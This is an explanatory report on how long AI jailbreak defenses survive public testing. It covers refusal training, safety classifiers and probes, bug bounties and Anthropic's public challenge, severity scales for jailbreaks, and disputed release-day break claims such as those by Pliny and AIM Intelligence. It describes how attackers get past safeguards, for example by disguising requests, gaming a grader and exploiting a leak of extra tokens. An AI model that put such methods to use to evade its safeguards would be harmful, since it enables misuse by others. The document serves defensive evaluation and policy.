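# How long new jailbreak defenses survive public adversarial testing

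## Jailbreaks, the defenses against them and how they are tested

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. The attacker only types messages, and does not break into the developer's computers or alter the model. In *Explained*, a newspaper guide to the subject, Kumari attributes the weakness to developers training the same model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Attackers exploit this, for example by disguising a request or by approaching it gradually over many innocent-looking messages.

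Many jailbreaks do little harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his work at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies (2025) distinguishes a model saying something toxic once from an attacker having a recipe that repeatedly gets accurate, harmful information. Developers spend most of their effort on these recipes, and on a few subjects where a recipe could help someone cause mass harm.

### Why biology, chemistry and cyber

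Those subjects are biological and chemical weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks. Models now know enough about them to be useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability.

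Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the attacker it has in mind in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). This person has a basic science education, wants to build a weapon, and needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. One leaked answer would not get them far, so Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across a wide range of blocked requests. When Anthropic first committed to defending against these techniques, they were easy to find and almost anyone could use them. OpenAI reasons in much the same way about biology, but in cybersecurity it also tracks failures on a single task if that task is an important step toward a severe attack.

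Anthropic admits that some of this is guesswork. It calls the possibility that AI will help individuals build such weapons "uncertain and not yet empirically established", and it cannot rule out that brief access to good advice would be enough.

### The layers of defense

Developers stack several defenses so that an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. Repairing each defense requires different changes, so some repairs can reach users sooner than others.

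The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. The training material includes jailbreak attempts, many written by other AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of high-risk biology attacks, against 5.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI designed those prompts to beat earlier models, although half of them came from an attacking model that it had kept out of Astra's training. Updating this layer changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so the developer then has to check that the model still does ordinary work. Astra's score for not refusing harmless biology questions fell from 0.989 to 0.978. Gains in refusal as large as Astra's came with a new model, so users had to wait for a release.

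A safety classifier is a separate automated system that reads inputs, outputs or the model's internal activity and blocks what looks harmful. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are language models trained on examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed. Because the classifier is separate, a developer can replace it without changing the main model. Anthropic says that it can build a new one in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another one to two hours, though deploying it sometimes takes days more. Overall, Anthropic allows one to ten days for such adjustments, and weeks to months when an attack exposes a flaw that requires a new technique or architecture. A new classifier must also be practical to use. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an early prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless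 questions and used too much computing power.

Probes are a type of classifier that needs less compute than others. They read the model's internal activity while it generates an answer, which takes almost no extra compute because the model has already produced that activity. In its 2026 account of its second-generation classifiers, Anthropic describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which examines both sides of the conversation. Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive because a false alarm at this stage triggers a second check rather than a refusal. The two stages together add about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement on Astra for higher-risk uses. When the probe raises an alarm, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen until a separate check clears or blocks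 it.

Updating a probe means retraining a small component, but patterns of internal activity differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its probes separately for each one. Adding probes in the first place took longer than updating them. In May 2025, Anthropic still listed classifiers that read a model's internals among the measures it might try if its existing defenses proved too weak.

Developers can also monitor accounts instead of single messages. Because no user is waiting for a reply, they can run slower and better classifiers over past conversations. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper review, and may then restrict, suspend or ban them. It also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it can apply to accounts it considers risky without new training. Account enforcement can come too late to prevent the first few harmful answers, but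 it can stop an attacker who needs dozens. Invited testers have permission to attack, so they presumably face less enforcement than a real attacker would.

Finally, developers limit who gets which version of a model. Both companies loosen some blocks for customers they have vetted, such as security researchers with a legitimate need. On OpenAI's test of writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under standard settings and 92% under the settings for vetted defenders. Developers can change eligibility rules and account settings without retraining anything. However, an attacker who steals a trusted customer's credentials can do whatever that customer is allowed to do without needing a jailbreak.

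### Where the evidence comes from

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses. A bug bounty program pays outsiders for weaknesses they report under set rules. Most of the public evidence on how long jailbreak defenses last comes from invited bounties, open challenges, government testing and reports from people who attack released models.

In an invited bounty, the developer chooses the attackers. People accepted into Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to the company's latest model with its current classifiers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. The maximum in 2025 was $26,000, which Anthropic calculated as $520 an hour for a skilled attacker who needed 50 hours. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*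 (2025) asked for one prompt that would get the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get five questions answered. OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward in July 2026 and made the program ongoing.

OpenAI opened the GPT-5 bounty after the model was already in use, while Anthropic's bounty, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, covered classifiers that the company had not yet deployed publicly. Participants in both companies' current programs sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's participants need permission to disclose the questions, details of the classifiers, and even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Outsiders therefore learn whether a defense was broken mainly when the company chooses to tell them.

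Anyone can take part in an open challenge. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a system guarded by an early version of its classifiers. Participants tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and a grader gave them feedback on the answers they got. *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's bounties, reports more than 300,000 chats and $55,000 in prizes shared among four teams that passed all eight levels. The advertised prizes were $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight with different jailbreaks and $20,000 for the first to do so with a single universal one.

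A public challenge leaves a fuller public record than a private bounty, but the record has gaps. HackerOne reports 339 participants, while Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question. If Anthropic is right, the figure excludes everyone who tried and failed to do so, and any estimate of how hard the system was to break should include them. The public also attacked a different system from the one Anthropic later deployed. The production classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer harmless requests, so it warned that they might also be less robust.

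Government testers see much more. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of safeguards before release, versions of the model without safeguards, and documentation that included known weaknesses. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores, which let them refine an attack that had nearly worked. They worked under voluntary agreements, with no prize, and continued testing after release. Anthropic patched some of what they found and restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak.

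The public sees little of this detail. The UK AI Security Institute says that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but its trends report does not name the systems when it compares how long they took to break. Four private firms tested Astra for OpenAI, with feedback on which stage of the defenses had blocked an attempt, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI also searched for new techniques itself, using Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and found jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI says it has added mitigations and is still testing them.

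After release, anyone with an account can try to jailbreak the model. These attackers see what ordinary users see and are usually unpaid. Developers try to collect their findings. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) offers a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats, and Anthropic has opened a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. Anthropic also pays threat-intelligence firms to monitor public forums and black markets. Attackers outside these programs choose what to publish, and may show one alarming answer without reporting how many attempts failed. Someone who plans to use or sell a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret.

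A jailbreak claimed on release day and a reassuring system card can both be accurate, though these sources often seem to contradict one another. Davies remarks that jailbreaking looks very easy on Twitter and may look very hard in company papers. He attributes much of the difference to what the attacker was after. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on the biological requests its developer had worked hardest to block, and about ten minutes on other harmful requests.

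### Hosted models and released weights

All the repairs described so far depend on the developer hosting the model, which means running it on servers the developer controls, where users send their requests. When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer can replace a classifier, and every later request goes through the new one.

Other developers release the weights, so anyone can download the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute, users can then cheaply remove refusal training with basic techniques and switch off any classifier that came with the model, and the developer can't patch weaknesses in copies that have already been downloaded. Some researchers are trying to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, but the institute says the evidence is early and it is unclear how well the method works. Theft of a hosted model's weights would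 have a similar effect to releasing them, which is why Anthropic counts it among its threats.

Released models also limit what a strong defense on a hosted model can achieve. In a report on systems released up to October 2025, the institute cites outside estimates that released models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. A hosted defense that holds can delay the spread of a dangerous capability while governments and others prepare, but probably cannot prevent it.

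The questions of how long a defense survives and whether a fix worked therefore apply mainly to hosted models, where the developer can respond to a break and attackers can try again. Suppose a developer announces a new defense for such a model and invites people to attack it. If someone breaks it within a week, or nobody breaks it in a month, what does that show about the defense?

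## What counts as a break

Any figure for how long a defense lasted depends on what its testers counted as a break, such as one forbidden answer or a full set of them. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, by the company's count, while four teams passed all eight.

Stricter definitions of a break generally give longer survival times. A universal jailbreak also counts as every lesser kind of break, so the first break of any kind can't come later than the first universal one, and it usually comes much earlier. A defense can be broken on its release day under a loose definition and remain unbroken months later under a strict one.

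Loose definitions of a jailbreak are common. Kumari cites Microsoft's definition: a technique that makes an AI system's safeguards fail, where the consequences depend on what those safeguards were for. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* attributes most public disputes to differing definitions: vendors tend to mean a complete and reliable bypass of all filters, while researchers often mean any method that gets restricted output, even if it works only sometimes. This account doesn't fit Anthropic, which calls even trivial bypasses jailbreaks but ranks them by how much harm they allow.

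### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

The ranking appears in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the company brought back Claude Fable 5 after a US government order led it to suspend the model. The ranking starts from the safety margin. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

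A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request inside the margin. The classifier should have blocked the request, but the answer is very unlikely to help anyone do harm. Other jailbreaks get the model to answer ambiguous requests, which could come from a defender or an attacker. Anthropic counts some of these as minor too, as long as they don't elicit the behaviors it most wants to prevent.

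A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behavior and little else. Anthropic considers these typically low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can do little with them. A universal jailbreak unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviors. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. At the end of June 2026, it said nobody had yet found a universal one for Fable 5.

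In a follow-up post, Anthropic classifies cybersecurity requests by how harmful it considers them. It prohibits writing ransomware. It calls developing exploits "high-risk dual use". Security professionals do this as part of their work, but Fable 5's classifiers should block it until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts. Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find is low-risk, and such requests make up much of the safety margin. Debugging is benign. A jailbreak that got Fable 5 to point out an easily found flaw would therefore be minor, and one that got it to write ransomware would be harmful.

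What counts as a minor jailbreak changes when a developer changes what it blocks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes updates after which the biology classifier blocks many fewer harmless requests than it did at launch, so some answers that once took a minor jailbreak are now available to anyone who asks. A developer that widens its safety margin by blocking more harmless requests gives attackers more chances at a minor jailbreak, even if harmful requests become harder to get through. The time to the first minor jailbreak is therefore a poor guide to how well a defense stops serious misuse.

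### How much a universal jailbreak has to unblock

Testers also set different thresholds for the most serious break, a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic invited people to attack its first prototype classifiers, it gave them ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. OpenAI's bounties also require answers to every question, all from a single prompt. The GPT-5 bounty has ten questions and the GPT-5.5 bounty has five. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the security of AI models, uses a lower threshold. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons.

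The same technique could easily count as universal in one test and fail another. Suppose a technique works on any given question 90% of the time, and success on one question doesn't affect the others. In a single pass, it would get answers to all ten questions 35% of the time and to all five questions in a shorter test 59% of the time. It would get at least eight out of ten, enough for FAR.AI's threshold, 93% of the time. A shorter test is therefore easier to beat, unless its questions are harder. The actual numbers would differ because real questions vary in difficulty and attackers can usually retry.

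The range of subjects a jailbreak covers also matters. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a universal jailbreak as added text that works across many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains. Its grading scheme ranks success within one domain below success across several. A technique that worked on chemistry requests but not on cybersecurity requests would be universal by FAR.AI's definition but only partway up CNAS's scale.

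A jailbroken model may answer every question and still give vague or wrong instructions, so the UK AI Security Institute looks for accuracy close to that of the same model without safeguards. This threshold is harder to meet than a count of answered questions and better reflects what an attacker would gain. However, applying it requires an unguarded version of the model, which most outsiders can't access.

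CNAS also considers a jailbreak's depth, meaning whether it works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended multi-step task. According to CNAS, Anthropic's model card for Fable 5 reports that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and took days to extend it to multi-step work. Anthropic later said that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, so it presumably did not count this one as universal.

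The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. In November 2026, it listed rates of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on requests for help with chemical weapons. These rates make models easy to compare, but they don't show whether any one technique would work on many different requests.

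### Whether partial jailbreaks should count

In February 2025, Anthropic announced that no participant in its first test had used a single jailbreak to get answers to all ten questions. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows AI closely, wrote on his blog that the goal disappointed him. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps in the protection.

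One reason to count only universal jailbreaks is that the attacker Anthropic has in mind needs dozens of answers and gains little from a trick that yields only one. Another is that narrow jailbreaks are so common that a test counting all of them might show nearly every defense failing quickly, which would make it hard to tell a much-improved defense from a weak one.

An attacker can combine several narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic's public challenge offered a smaller prize for this. Someone with eight narrow jailbreaks would get the same forbidden answers as someone with one universal jailbreak, but with more work. A test that recorded only universal jailbreaks would not count this attacker's success.

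Universal jailbreaks are a sensible main measure for biological weapons, where the attacker needs sustained help, but a much less sensible one for cyberattacks, where one success can be enough. If a model finds a single unknown flaw in software that millions of people use, the attacker may not need anything else from it. OpenAI already tracks failures on individual cyber tasks for this reason. For both kinds of attack, testers could record how many questions each attacker got past the defense, so that readers could apply whichever threshold they preferred.

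### Anthropic's severity scale

A ladder with three rungs can't separate a narrow jailbreak that hardly matters from one that exposes a power grid. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of a finer scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity or CJS, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its model is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four axes:

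- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or significant help to experts, that would have severe consequences if misused. The score falls if an attacker would need expertise to separate the good output from the bad.
- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
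- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to produce a working attack, for someone who already knows the technique.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The grader adds the four scores to get a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops scoring and assigns CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of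 a database attack, like those in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

Graders can raise the calculated level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it for an output that is severe by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely deployed software. A narrow technique could find such a flaw and still get a low total because it would score low on breadth. Graders might also raise the level for a weakness that will take a long time to fix, or one that becomes more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks.

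Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at the time and got it to find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it then. If someone jailbroke a model to do the same thing today, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The rule against lowering a score doesn't prevent this, since a grader today would calculate a new score by comparing the model with today's tools.

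A break's CJS level can change while the defense stays the same, which makes the scale awkward for measuring how long defenses last. As other models catch up, breaks of an old defense are rated less severe. Publication has the opposite effect. A jailbreak that a researcher reports privately in June and posts online in August gets a higher discoverability score in August, although the safeguards were equally weak in both months. Both features suit Anthropic's purpose of deciding how urgently to respond. Anyone using CJS levels to compare defenses would need to keep the grading date constant, and should probably look at capability gain and breadth separately from the total.

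0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, ignores what attackers could already do without a jailbreak when it scores one. Its score is a weighted sum of how widely attackers can adapt the technique to different subjects (30%), how faithful the answers are to what the attacker wanted (30%), the share of vendors affected (25%) and the share of models affected (15%). In a worked example, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 6.95 out of 10 to a technique that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects, and produces answers that are 80% faithful. A technique that got several models to explain Log4Shell could score well with 0DIN and still be CJS-0.

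Anthropic's approach, however, seems to be spreading. In late 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released the first version of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four axes very similar to Anthropic's, each scored from zero to three, with capability gain again limiting the final rating. A three for capability gain means that the jailbroken model is about as capable in cyberattacks as one with no safeguards, which is similar to the UK institute's threshold. A three for scope requires success in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero is not necessarily harmless, and it advises against relying on the framework while it collects comments until December 21.

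Experience with software flaws suggests some caution about any such score. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random, because the score left out whether anyone was exploiting the flaw and what the affected system did. Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak scores to have the same problem. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than a jailbroken model that controls a company's servers, even if the technique is identical.

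### When developers grade their own models

Developers mostly decide for themselves how serious a break of their model is. If a company classifies a universal jailbreak as narrow, its defense appears to survive longer.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies have good reason not to admit to a universal jailbreak, because it damages their claim that their models withstood outside testing, which they like to advertise. In the bounties for biological and chemical risks, companies grade submissions against rubrics that participants can't see. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He reports that companies listen to its findings but, despite these contacts, contest their severity.

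The Fable 5 case shows how much discretion a grader has. The Amazon report that preceded the US order included one case in which the model wrote code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic lists exploit development among the things Fable 5 should refuse, yet it classed the jailbreak as minor, partly because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The break looks harmful if graded by the type of request, but minor if graded by what an attacker would gain. Anthropic's choice is defensible, and Techzine agreed in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* that the jailbreak was minor at most, though it admitted knowing very little about the specifics. But Anthropic was choosing the standard for its own model while the government's restrictions were in force, and it stood to benefit from a mild grade.

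Google made a similar argument after FAR.AI reported hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. Jailbreaks do vary in severity, but an outsider would need a published severity grade for each of these to judge whether they were mild.

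Attackers' own grades are not necessarily more reliable than developers'. Security companies sell testing and protection, so they benefit when a break sounds alarming, and independent jailbreakers may want attention. Developers also know things that others don't, including what their model can do without safeguards. This suggests that developers should keep grading but let others check the results.

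Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish rubrics detailed enough for a biologist or security expert to apply, and that an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the override would appear in published statistics. In the longer run, they want a third party to do the grading. FAR.AI might well benefit from such a system, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

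CNAS would instead have the US government reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity. Resilient Cyber prefers an established security organization such as OWASP, and discloses that its author helped found OWASP's AI scoring project. The Frontier Model Forum's framework would at least keep companies from using different scales, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because the Forum's members include the companies whose models it would rate.

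### Claims made soon after a release

These definitions are most useful in the days after a new model comes out, when people claim to have broken it within minutes or hours. A checker needs to know which model wrote the answers, how many different requests the technique worked on and whether the answers were accurate to place such a claim on the ladder, but these early claims seldom include all of this.

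Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within about 48 hours, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had bypassed its safeguards. @IT's *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026) dates a press report of the claim to June 11 and adds that nobody had confirmed any use of Fable 5 in a real attack. The public evidence was mostly screenshots. According to HEAL Security, they showed step-by-step guidance on exploiting a deliberately vulnerable program whose usual protections were turned off, and an explanation of a chemical reaction associated with making methamphetamine.

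Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence of anyone bypassing its strongest safeguards to get genuinely dangerous content. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* distinguishes getting a model past a refusal in conversation from defeating the separate classifier that blocks high-risk subjects. Daily Security Review notes that neither the details of the bypass nor those of Anthropic's objections were fully public, so outsiders had little to check. They would also have needed to confirm that Fable 5 wrote the answers, because the less capable Opus 4.8 responds when a classifier blocks a request.

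On the published evidence, this was probably a minor jailbreak. Exploiting a program built to be vulnerable is a standard classroom exercise, so the capability gain would be close to zero and the CJS level would be 0. The chemistry answer suggests that the technique was not limited to cybersecurity, but methamphetamine is not a weapon of mass harm. The mild screenshots don't show that the technique would have failed on harder requests, though, because a responsible jailbreaker wouldn't post the most dangerous answers he obtained. Anthropic said on June 30 that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then seemed minor, but this was again the developer's own assessment.

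AIM Intelligence, a security company in Seoul, reports in its press release *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026) that it broke Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, within half an hour of the model's release in February and obtained detailed instructions for making sarin and smallpox. The company calls the weakness "near-universal" because the attack worked on multiple sensitive topics.

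If the instructions were accurate, this was at least a narrow harmful jailbreak and possibly a universal one. But AIM's release didn't include the name of any outside expert who had checked them, the number of questions the team tried, or how often the technique worked. AIM sells automated red-teaming and protective software, so the announcement also advertised its products. The speed alone proves little, because Davies's team found that jailbreaks took ten minutes for ordinary harmful requests and five hours for the best-protected biological ones. Half an hour would be unremarkable for the first kind but impressive for the second.

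The same press release mentions an earlier break of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in under five minutes. The only output it describes is a satirical presentation mocking the model's own failure. AIM may have neutralized the model's filters, as it says, but a joke presentation isn't harmful, so the example doesn't establish even a narrow harmful jailbreak.

On July 24, 2026, Pliny made his broadest claim, that he could break all the leading models, but he did not publish the technique. If the claim were true and the technique worked on a wide range of dangerous requests, it would belong at the top of the ladder, but nobody can place it there without details. Five days later, FAR.AI reported that its search had found no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Pliny could still be right, because FAR.AI built its attacks from publicly documented techniques and he may have had a new one.

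## Measuring survival in days, hours and attempts

AIM Intelligence timed its break of Claude Opus 4.6 from when Anthropic released the model. It could also have counted the hours its team worked or the prompts they tried. These are all ways to measure time to break, and the same break can look quick by one and slow by another. Time to break is how long a defense was under attack before the first break of a stated kind.

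Calendar time is the easiest measure to check, because outsiders need only two dates. It also suggests how soon a developer might need a replacement. However, it doesn't show how many people were attacking, if any. Person-hours add up the time that all the attackers spent, so ten people working for an hour count as ten person-hours. Attempts are the messages they sent. Person-hours and attempts both measure exposure, the total attack effort a defense has faced. Dividing the number of breaks by the exposure estimates the break rate, which is the expected number of breaks per person-hour or per thousand messages.

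Survival time also depends on the chosen start date. The count could start when the developer announces the defense, when it opens the defense to attackers, or when private testers first try a prototype, and these dates can be months apart. The end date can be unclear too, because an attacker may succeed on one day and report it on another, and the developer may need several more days to decide whether the jailbreak is universal.

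Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers are a good case for comparing these clocks, because the company published dates, hours and message counts for them.

### How Anthropic trained the classifiers

The classifiers are based on a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. A version of Claude trained to help with any request then wrote example requests and answers for every category. Anthropic created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also added harmless requests from contractors so that the classifiers would learn what ordinary use looks like.

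When Anthropic left out the examples based on the harmless categories, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

Anthropic used the examples to train two classifiers, one that reads the user's message and one that reads the model's answer as it is written. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. By then the user has seen the beginning, so the classifier has to react early. In one check, Anthropic found that the system had stopped the answer too late in about 1% of jailbreak attempts.

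Anthropic's best-known results come from an automated test in which its classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. But they wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in a graduate-level science test.

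The 86% depends partly on how Anthropic chose the prompts. It kept only those that worked against a model with no safety training. Prompts written by people in the invited bounty were much weaker on average. In a random sample, 16% got a harmful answer from a model with no safety training, 14% from a model with ordinary refusal training, and 0.5% once Anthropic added the classifiers used in that bounty. The classifiers greatly reduced the rate of harmful answers in both tests, but the rates without them were very different.

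None of these percentages is a survival time, because nobody could revise a prompt after it failed. For that, Anthropic needed people.

### The invited bounty

In Anthropic's first large test with people, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that worked on all ten forbidden questions. The test lasted two months, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for such a jailbreak.

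Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimated that 183 of them were active. It counted participants as active if they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked at least three of those messages. News reports often give the number of people as 183. The Decoder (2025), for example, wrote that Anthropic had recruited 183 people.

The usual figure of 3,000 hours is also an estimate. Anthropic divided its usage logs into equal intervals and assumed that a participant was working during any interval in which they sent a message. It chose the intervals' length to match the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "more than 3,000 hours" is close to the bottom of the range. Anthropic adds that the whole range may be too high, because people may overstate how long they work.

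A language model graded each answer by comparing it with a list of points that typically appeared in answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average for those unguarded answers. For most of the program, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. They sent in 113 reports. Nine of these passed on more than six questions, but none passed on all ten. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, the best participant passed on only six questions across all their reports.

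Anthropic found that many of the highest-scoring reports had exploited the grader, for instance with very long answers that happened to cover enough of the expected points. It thinks the scores greatly overstate how useful these answers would be to an attacker. If so, judging the classifiers by those scores underrates them.

Another of Anthropic's decisions favored the classifiers. One report initially appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that a deployment mistake had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. It did not count the report, because the classifier itself had worked. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure the classifier, but an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed. If survival time were measured for the whole system, it would have ended with this report. Anthropic seems to have accepted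 this, since it later listed reliable infrastructure as a security requirement and warned that bugs can act as jailbreaks.

The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, nearly all of it presumably harmless. A classifier that blocked everything would never be broken, so a survival time means little without the refusal rate.

### The public challenge

Anthropic announced the classifiers on February 3, 2025, and opened its public challenge the same day. The challenge almost certainly tested a different system from the invited bounty, so the hours from the two shouldn't be added together as if they were exposure for a single defense. The prototype in the bounty covered four kinds of weapons, while the challenge covered only chemical weapons, as did the improved classifiers in Anthropic's automated test. Anthropic doesn't explicitly identify the version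 in the challenge, but it had already described the prototype as impractical and was inviting people to try its new technique.

Participants in the challenge also got faster feedback. The automated grader compared each answer with one from an unguarded model, and participants could run it again if it didn't return a grade. According to Anthropic, this feedback made the attackers' task easier than in real life, where they would have to follow the model's instructions to learn whether they worked. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic calculates that fixing its errors would have changed 0.26% of all results. The company regraded the submissions of two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

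Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, although it would have tried to patch them on a real product. This helped the attackers, but it makes the result easier to interpret because everyone was attacking the same defense.

For five days, nobody passed all eight questions. Four participants, one of them a team of two, passed them all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It called another borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The remaining two didn't meet its criteria. Anthropic paid all four, although only two had won the advertised prizes.

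In 2026, Anthropic wrote that people had found one universal jailbreak in a "bug bounty program" for its first classifiers. It almost certainly meant the public challenge, not the invited bounty that it had called a bug bounty in 2025. Only the public challenge produced exactly one universal jailbreak. By Anthropic's own count, the invited bounty produced none, and a later bounty on the same generation of classifiers produced four that answered every question. The name also loosely fits the challenge, which had cash prizes and which Anthropic ran with HackerOne, as it does its bounties.

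### How many people took part

Anthropic's main figures for the challenge cover only the 339 people who passed at least one question, because the company wanted to know how the system performed against experienced jailbreakers. In total, 13,960 people tried the challenge, according to a footnote. The table shows Anthropic's totals for both groups and some averages calculated from them.

| | People who passed at least one question | Everyone |
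|---|---|---|
| People | 339 | 13,960 |
| Hours | about 3,700 | over 10,000 |
| Messages | over 300,000 | over 800,000 |
| Hours per person | about 11 | about 0.7 |
| Messages per person | about 900 | about 57 |
| Hours per full pass | about 925 | over 2,500 |
| Hours per universal jailbreak | about 3,700 | over 10,000 |

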